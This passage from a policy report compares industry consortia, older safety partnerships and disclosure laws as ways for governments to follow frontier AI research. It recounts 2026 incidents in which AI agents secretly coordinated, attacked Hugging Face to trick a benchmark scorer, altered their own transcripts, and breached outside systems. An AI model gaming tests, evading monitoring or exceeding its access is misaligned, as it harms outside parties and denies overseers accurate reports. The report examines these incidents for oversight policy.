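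### Shared tests and outside members

Other consortia give outsiders more of a role, but the outsiders do not necessarily see more.

| Body | Who sets the agenda | Who sees the raw information | Signals that reach a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member companies | The member companies | Hints about research agendas; nothing regular about unreleased models |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and other members | MLCommons and, for speed tests, other participants | The performance of new computing hardware |
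| Partnership on AI | A board of company and non-profit representatives | Each company keeps its own | Almost none |
| South Korea's AI safety consortium | The state's AI Safety Institute, with its members | The organisations working on each project | Some information on Korean developers' research agendas |
| Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | A government agency and leading corporate members | The company under test and any tester it hires | Almost none |

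MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began in 2020, is best known for tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. In its training test, companies train the same model to the same level of quality and report how long it takes. Other participants can examine the entries before MLCommons publishes them. Companies may also enter systems that are not on sale yet if they expect to offer them soon. Officials can therefore sometimes get a few months' notice of how powerful the next generation of chips will be, but the results don't show how many chips a company has ordered or what it will do with them.

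In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots with more than 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. MLCommons grades each system from "poor" to "excellent", and keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. A government can use the grades to compare products without relying on each company's own tests. But the grades measure how a chatbot responds to harmful requests, not what it could do without its safeguards, so they are of little help in predicting what its developer will be able to build next.

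Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a place where companies could work with charities, universities and the media on how to use AI responsibly. Its board includes companies and non-profits. It is less involved in testing, and it publishes guidance, including advice to developers on releasing powerful models safely. Membership does not give a charity access to a company's unreleased models, so the charity's representatives cannot check the facts behind the policies they question.

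Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Other groups stayed, and some may have had influence that never became public. But a government trying to follow research learns much less from a body where companies discuss principles than from one where they compare measurements.

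### South Korea and Singapore

In South Korea, the government organises the consortium. In November 2024, the science ministry opened a national AI Safety Institute inside a state-funded electronics research institute. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research organisations, including the internet company Naver, agreed to work with the AI Safety Institute on safety policy, testing and research.

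The institute can therefore propose the questions, and its staff can work on them with company staff. It should learn more about Korean developers' research priorities this way than it would from a body like the Frontier Model Forum, because its officials can see which problems a company's specialists want help with. But a cooperation agreement does not by itself oblige Naver to reveal an unpublished training method or hand over a model, and the government learns little from it about the American companies at the frontier.

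Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. The agency sets the foundation's direction together with leading members, which at the launch included Google, IBM and Microsoft. More than 60 other organisations joined as general members.

The foundation develops open-source testing software that a company runs on its own computers. A bank can use it to check whether its lending system treats customers consistently, without sending their records to the government. This makes companies more willing to test, but the agency sees only the results they choose to share.

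In 2025 the foundation and the agency arranged for 16 testing firms to examine AI applications at 17 organisations. The Singaporean government learned from these tests how hard it is to judge an AI system once a hospital or a bank has built it into its work. The applications were already in use or close to it, and the companies that supplied the underlying models did not have to reveal what they were training next.

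## The case for partnership, tested on three older examples

Governments that work with AI companies rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Companies know things about AI research that the government cannot find out in other ways.
2. They share more when sharing is voluntary and they have protection from punishment, publicity and rivals.
3. Officials can understand what companies tell them and put it to use.
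4. What the government learns is worth the influence that companies gain in return.

The argument depends on all four. If officials learn a great deal but cannot use it, for example, they have given companies influence for nothing. American chipmakers, airlines and nuclear operators have run similar partnerships long enough to show where the argument holds.

### What officials can measure for themselves

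A government could try to follow AI without asking companies for anything. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that officials test products on sale, count research papers by subject, follow benchmark scores, and track the data, computing power and money going into research. Officials would see only what an ordinary customer can see. NIST took this approach in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that many were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

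Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments could have anticipated many of their recent surprises. Researchers had worked on the technologies involved for over a decade and had published much of the work openly. A government that does its own measurement is also not indebted to companies, and it trains staff who can advise other departments. Epoch AI and similar groups now do much of this measurement without official powers.

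But outside measurement has missed a lot of what matters at the frontier. For example, estimates of Anthropic's training runs were wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know about some systems before developers build them, such as those that can automate AI research, and warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Even Whittlestone and Clark expected that some security monitoring might involve confidential exchanges with industry.

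Partnership is therefore most useful for learning about things outsiders can see little of, such as unreleased models. Outside measurement is still worth paying for, because officials can use it to check companies' answers. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that if governments did not build this capacity, industry would fund measurements that suited its own interests. This has partly happened, in that Anthropic chose the three measurements it offers the public, though UK AISI now does much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do.

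### Why protect those who share

The evidence that protection encourages sharing comes mainly from aviation. According to NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reasons that an operator who fears punishment for an honest mistake may hide it. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew who, the year before, landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower, and reported themselves. They told investigators that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix it before another crew made the same mistake.

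Protecting people who report errors can also protect careless behaviour. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's poor guidance on one reporting programme had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse", according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. He wanted the agency to tell airline employees that the programme was not an amnesty. To prevent this problem, the FAA protects only inadvertent errors. It still takes legal action over reckless behaviour and can stop an airline from flying.

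AI companies also keep secrets because of competition, and leniency does not change that. Once the pilots knew they were safe from punishment, they had nothing to gain by keeping quiet about the lights, but an AI company would still want to hide a new training method from its rivals. Protection from punishment should therefore help officials learn about accidents and near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test, but not much about plans and methods. A company needs to know exactly who will see its plans and methods before it shares them.

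### Whether officials can use what they hear

Few people understand frontier AI well, and many of them work for AI companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains that governments overseeing other technical industries also struggle to rely on their own staff alone when experts are scarce and private employers pay more. An official who cannot judge a company's explanation has to take it on trust.

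Governments can hire or borrow some of the expertise, as UK AISI has done. Whittlestone and Clark suggest bringing in outsiders for specialised work while officials set the questions and keep the main data and tools. But the findings also have to reach someone who will act on them. CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the White House's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and more expert testers would not have changed that.

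### What companies get in return

People who explain a technology to officials can also tell them which rules they consider unworkable, and officials who need the next briefing have a reason to listen. Whittlestone and Clark were particularly worried about standards. They warned that if governments didn't help write them, companies could be left to assess their own work, much as Boeing's employees did when the FAA let them approve parts of the company's aircraft.

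Supporters of partnership reply that a government can keep the collection of information separate from lobbying. The oil spill commission recommended this for offshore drilling. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, the commission considered the American Petroleum Institute, which both lobbies for the industry and writes its standards, "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". The commission wanted any new safety institute to operate apart from the American Petroleum Institute.

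Separation limits the influence, but the knowledge may still not be worth the influence that remains. Nobody can measure the two on the same scale, so the best evidence is what governments have received from such partnerships and what they have given up.

### SEMATECH and the chip roadmaps

In the 1980s, American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan, and defence advisers saw a possible threat to national security. Fourteen companies, including Intel and IBM, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH (for semiconductor manufacturing technology) in 1987 and 1988. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) puts its budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Under the original plan, each member paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

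Members did some research together and competed on the rest. They and others in their industry also compared figures that companies normally keep private, which revealed differences that no company could have found in its own records. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *The U.S. Experience* recalled that American factories got 80–90% of their wafers (the silicon discs used to make chips) to the end of the production line, while Japanese factories managed 98%.

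The industry also planned research together, using documents called roadmaps. Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government agreed on how small the features of a chip should be in each of roughly the next 15 years. They then worked out what each machine and material would have to achieve to keep to that schedule, and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. An official could see from the red entries which problems the industry had to solve and by when, without learning any company's solution. The forecasts were also partly self-fulfilling, because suppliers designed their machines to meet the schedule.

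SEMATECH's own projects were shorter-term. About 80% of its research money went to work it expected to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, but economists disagree about how much SEMATECH helped. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in 1992 that SEMATECH had shown such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. Irwin and Klenow, in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that companies had stopped duplicating one another's work, and saw no reason for the government to subsidise SEMATECH.

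Flamm and Wang found substantial errors in Irwin and Klenow's results. They added companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still too imprecise to settle the question. They had more confidence in the evidence from how members spent their own money. Three companies left in 1992, but when the subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members kept the consortium going and contributed more than before. Those members must have found it useful, though this does not show what the public got for its half of the funding.

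SEMATECH and the roadmaps are good evidence that companies can show a government where research is heading without giving away their secrets. But they are poor evidence about whether companies can use this kind of help to weaken safety rules, because the Defense Department was paying for research and did not regulate chip safety.

Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. It has few leading companies, they depend on many of the same suppliers, and the law that gave SEMATECH partial antitrust protection still covers joint research. But SEMATECH's members could discuss the machines they all bought, while AI companies compete on the research methods themselves. Federal money would also matter less. The Defense Department's $100 million a year would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, or about three days if we triple it for inflation.

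AI research also lacks a timetable that everyone accepts. The roadmaps for chips were built on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Whittlestone and Clark cite Moore's law as a pattern that helped policymakers plan. UK AISI has measured a trend in models' hacking ability, but the next two models it reported on were well above that trend.

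Companies and officials would find it easier to agree on a roadmap of safety problems than on a roadmap of abilities. For example, they could set out how reliably a developer should be able to monitor AI agents before letting them work alone for a day, a week or a month, and mark in red the standards that nobody can yet meet. From the dates by which companies wanted each problem solved, officials could infer roughly when those companies expected to have such agents.

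### Airlines and a trusted intermediary

In 1997, two US commissions called for an 80% cut in the aviation accident rate by 2007. The country had averaged six fatal commercial accidents a year in the mid-1990s, and GAO estimated that growth in air traffic could raise this to nine. Also in 1997, the FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its members look for the causes of accidents and for warning signs in ordinary flights, agree on remedies and ask airlines to adopt them voluntarily. By 2018 they had agreed on more than 100 remedies.

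Airlines are reluctant to show their raw safety records to the regulator, the FAA, or to one another, so they give them to a trusted intermediary, the non-profit research organisation MITRE. With FAA funding, MITRE runs a shared system called ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing). It receives flight-recorder data and employees' reports of their own mistakes, keeps them confidential and produces combined results.

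For example, pilots' reports in ASIAS showed that ground-proximity alarms sometimes went off when there seemed to be no danger, and that crews were starting to take them less seriously. Analysts worked out what was triggering the alarms, CAST agreed on two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. An airline looking only at its own flights might have blamed its pilots. By September 2020, ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations, according to HSToday.

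The FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures this risk in full planeloads of people killed rather than by counting fatal accidents, so a crash that kills a tenth of the people on board counts as 0.1. In CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

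CAST was not the only cause of the improvement. The FAA also mentions new aircraft and regulations, and flying was already becoming safer. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every decade for five decades. That trend would have left the 2008 risk at 50% of its 1998 level, while the FAA's figure implies 17%. CAST may therefore have had a large effect, but the two measures differ, and major crashes are so rare that a single one can change the result. The FAA's period also ends just before a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

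The shared data system accounts for even less of the fall, because it began only around 2008, when the fall was nearly over. Its benefits are easier to see in particular repairs, such as the one to the ground alarms, than in the national death rate.

Officials have also had trouble using the data. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA did not give its safety inspectors national trends from ASIAS that could have improved their oversight of airlines. The agency also had no robust way to prioritize analyses.

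In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the same airport since late 2021. The government already had these records before the collision, but had left the helicopter route open.

AI companies could share their near misses through an intermediary. Anthropic searched only its own transcripts for incidents like those it had reported in July 2026. An intermediary could look for the same failure in several companies' records and warn all of them without naming the source. Like airlines, AI companies have reason to fear that one company's disaster will scare the public away from all of them.

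Anonymity would be harder to protect with so few developers than with 41 airlines. The intermediary would also need a common format, because each AI company decides what to record about its agents, whereas flight recorders take similar measurements on every aircraft.

The airlines' cooperation is also not entirely voluntary. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS have identified, and may watch it more closely if it has not. AI companies have no equivalent regulator checking how they respond to warnings.

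ASIAS covers aircraft already in service and does not reveal what manufacturers plan to build. An AI version could reveal slightly more about what is coming, because companies use unreleased models internally. If several companies reported that agents had ruined long research projects, officials would learn that companies now trusted agents with such work.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) recounts that operators realised they were "hostages of each other", because one company's carelessness could turn the public against them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, continued its own inspections.

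INPO has a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, according to its own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Operators lend it some of these staff for 18 to 24 months and send several hundred other people each year for shorter assignments.

*Changing Business as Usual* describes how the inspections worked around 2010. About 20 inspectors, some from other companies' plants, prepared for two weeks and spent two more at the site. They watched the staff deal with simulated emergencies and gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met the heads of all the nuclear companies in private and showed them every plant's grade. If a plant had a 4, its chief executive had to explain why on the spot.

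Operators also have financial reasons to listen to INPO. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspection reports to set their premiums. INPO keeps the reports from the public, but if it discovers that an operator has broken federal rules without reporting it, it makes sure the NRC finds out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports that INPO once got two top executives at a nuclear company dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

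American plants have become much safer since then. Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that the NRC put 85 of the 94 operating reactors in its highest performance category for 2024. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade body, NEI, cites NRC models in which the risk at a range of representative plants fell to between a third and a seventh of its earlier level. It also credits the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain.

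Inspectors still missed serious problems. INPO began special reviews in 2003 after leaks corroded important parts of several reactors' cooling systems. In the best-known case, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

Self-policing has failed badly without a strong regulator behind it. The oil spill commission cites a voluntary programme that the US financial regulator started in 2004, which left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The nuclear partnership also has a drawback, since the NRC relies on INPO for some of the operating data it uses in oversight. But the NRC has kept its own inspectors and can revoke a plant's licence, so it has given up little power in return for the information it gets.

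The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which has much less money and power.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $110 million | $3 million in revenue in 2025 |
| Members | All US nuclear operators | Six AI companies |
| Board | Chief executives | Mostly policy executives |
| Inspections of members | About every two years | None |
| Pressure on a careless member | Other chief executives, insurance costs, suspension and the regulator | No published penalties |
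| Reports to government | Makes sure the regulator learns of violations | No announced regular channel |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that the Forum could be the start of something like INPO, but that the Forum has "a very long way to go". It proposes compulsory insurance as a way to bring companies together before a disaster forces them to act. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety rules are mostly optimistic that those lessons can be adapted.

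Peer inspection will probably be one of the hardest parts to copy. An engineer who inspects another company's reactor learns little that would help take away that company's customers, but a Google researcher inspecting OpenAI would see its training methods. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors who do not work for competitors, or independent evaluators such as METR.

AI companies also need no federal licence to operate. The White House has shown that it can delay or restrict a model, but it decides case by case, so a company cannot tell whether better safety practices would protect it. A nuclear operator knows which rules it must follow and what it could lose by breaking them.

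The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could hire its own inspectors. Inspectors working inside the companies could see how staff supervise AI agents and how much of the research the agents do. But a duty to report only violations, like INPO's, would not get this information to the government, because a company breaks no rule by finding a faster way to train its next model. The authority would need a separate duty to tell officials about major changes in research.

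## Voluntary and compulsory disclosure compared

AI companies had a series of accidents in 2026, and in most cases they could choose whether to tell a government. Their choices help show whether officials can rely on voluntary disclosure or need laws that require it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some had impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave each other messages in the system they used to install software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on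 Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

- **11–13 July.** The attack reaches its peak.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
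- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raises an alert.
- **20 July.** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility.

OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had done. It went public a day later, sooner than most reporting laws would have required. A duty to report known incidents would not have shortened that initial delay, and could even reward poor monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* therefore recommends that California also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

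### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

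OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had handled its investigation and planned to fix the problems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigation therefore did not cover what the company knew and when.

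OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

Even with these limits, an official could infer from the two reports that OpenAI was developing agents that keep working on a problem much longer than those on sale. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the company called "highly persistent", and Forlini adds that OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products can. But the official would have learned this only because the agents had attacked another company.

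The investigators also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. A government agency that needs a company's permission to investigate would face the same pressure to keep the company willing to grant it.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators would probably also learn a good deal about unpublished training methods, so companies have a commercial reason to refuse such access.

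### Incidents that took longer to come out

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September, about three months later, even though the government was itself the victim. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

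By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems, and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

The public learned of these other cases after the Hugging Face attack became news. OpenAI may have found some of its own cases only when it searched its records for similar behaviour, so the delay does not prove that it was hiding them. No new law took effect that July, so publicity and the expectation that more cases would come out anyway probably did more to prompt the disclosures than any legal duty.

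### The White House accord

The US government's main response was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
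2. A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and auditors.

All of this information goes to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to send anything to a government, so an OpenAI director could learn under the accord that the company's agents had escaped from a test, while officials would have to wait for an announcement.

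The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

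The accord also has no stated method for checking whether companies keep their promises. Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it until about mid-February 2027 to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It began by asking the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That report might improve policy, but writing it does not involve inspecting six companies' controls.

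The accord could still help officials indirectly. External auditors will produce new records, and a later law or subpoena could require companies to hand them over.

### The federal rule that Trump revoked

For a time the US government had a broader right to information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, their protections against model theft, and their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power.

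In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter, including on relevant work they planned for the next six months. It would have been one of the few American rules requiring companies to disclose research before doing it. On 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had prompted it.

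The rule would have told officials about large training runs months in advance, without their having to estimate them from chip shipments. But a company could have reported a planned run without explaining a new training method, and by Anthropic's account most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), the law's logic is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims.

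Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or injury.
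- A catastrophic risk becomes reality. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

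The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The fourth category comes closest to covering the attack, because some agents altered their own transcripts. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a few small alterations did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

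The computing threshold is a separate obstacle. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used to train the persistent internal model. Lowering the threshold, as Anthropic recommends, would not by itself have made the attack reportable. The state would also have to count a model's escape or cyberattack as an incident even if no one is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI proposes this change and would also require developers to report near misses and incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

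A less conspicuous provision of SB 53 is more useful for following research. It normally requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal what an unreleased model can do. But the companies choose which assessments to carry out, so the company whose model had learned to correct laboratory mistakes could leave that ability out by not assessing it. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the law does not authorise the office to share the summaries, even with CAISI, whose staff could interpret them best.

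New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

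### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more information about research than the state laws do. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can also demand technical documents, including descriptions of training methods, and can test a model itself if the documents are not enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers.

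A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each major model by the time they release it. The report covers how they trained the model and whether they use it to develop other models. Signatories also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. These estimates are among the most direct information about research direction that any government receives under a standing arrangement, though a company can give a wide range of dates.

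The AI Act is weaker on accidents. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but lawmakers defined those incidents with finished AI products in mind. The definition covers death, serious damage to health, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that damages nothing physical may fall outside it. The Commission interprets the duty as including serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives signatories five days to report one, but neither the Commission's interpretation nor the code binds a court.

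OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about RubyGems, according to the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had less to lose by reporting the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered its own role, so a report to the AI Office could not have exposed a secret incident.

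Unreleased models are another gap, because the AI Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release its persistent internal model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Act applies to the attack more naturally through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI released on 9 July. If the attack had involved only the internal model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not disclosing it.

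### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can demand documents and testimony under powers that long predate modern AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

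A subpoena can reach records that no reporting law covers, such as an engineer's email warning about a test. But the FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, so its lawyers will look for evidence that a company misled or harmed its customers. They may come across plans for the next model but have no reason to analyse them. An investigation also mostly concerns past events and ends when the case closes.

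### The routes side by side

The table shows the main duties, with the accord for comparison.

| Route | What companies must disclose | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty | Signals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Training plans, security, red-teaming results, large computing clusters | Commerce Department | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | $10,000 or a year in prison | Computing plans; some abilities of unreleased models |
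| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for most incidents; every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation | Some abilities of unreleased models |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents | Office in the state financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Almost none |
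| EU AI Act and code | Large training runs, serious incidents, model reports; more on request | EU AI Office | Two weeks for training runs; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Computing, training methods, AI's role in research, and abilities of models intended for Europe |
| FTC subpoenas | Whatever the agency demands for its investigation | FTC | By the date in the demand | Penalties for contempt if a company defies a court order | Potentially all five, if relevant to consumer protection |
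| White House accord | Nothing | No government body | No deadline | None | None |

None of these routes regularly covers research agendas and staffing. The US federal government now has less standing access to information about American companies' research than the EU does. The AI Act allows European regulators to share some of what they learn with their American counterparts, so the federal government could learn about an American company from the EU.

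### Does compulsion drive out candour?

Companies and some officials argue that legal duties make firms less open. When a report can lead to a fine, lawyers review every sentence and staff stop volunteering information. Companies may also run fewer tests, as they can under SB 53's rule on internal use. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about RubyGems, which also fits the argument, since a company with a defined duty can decide that an incident falls just outside it.

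Companies still disclosed information voluntarily in the summer of 2026, when SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty already applied. OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' reasoning, and three companies published incidents that California did not require them to report. This suggests that modest legal duties leave room for voluntary disclosure. It is only weak evidence against the argument that any legal duty is enough to silence companies, because the duties were narrow and the Hugging Face attack was already public.

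In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the state to make the law stricter, though the company had once opposed it. This was in OpenAI's interest, because it had already borne much of the burden of disclosure and a stronger law would impose the same duties on its rivals.

Supporters of compulsory disclosure reply that voluntary sharing works only when it is backed by law. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records "to little avail". The FTC, by contrast, could compel disclosure. In aviation and nuclear power, companies share information with an intermediary while a regulator keeps the power to inspect them.

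Governments can also learn about unreleased models through voluntary access. UK AISI cannot require companies to share a model, but they have given it early access to many, and its tests have revealed more about unreleased models than California's law has. Voluntary access is less dependable, as the British found when the White House asked companies to hold their models back.

Penalties and protection can also work together. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost sales and lawsuits. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-four chance that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then loses the same $20 million and pays a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper when

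20 < 0.25 × (20 + *F*),

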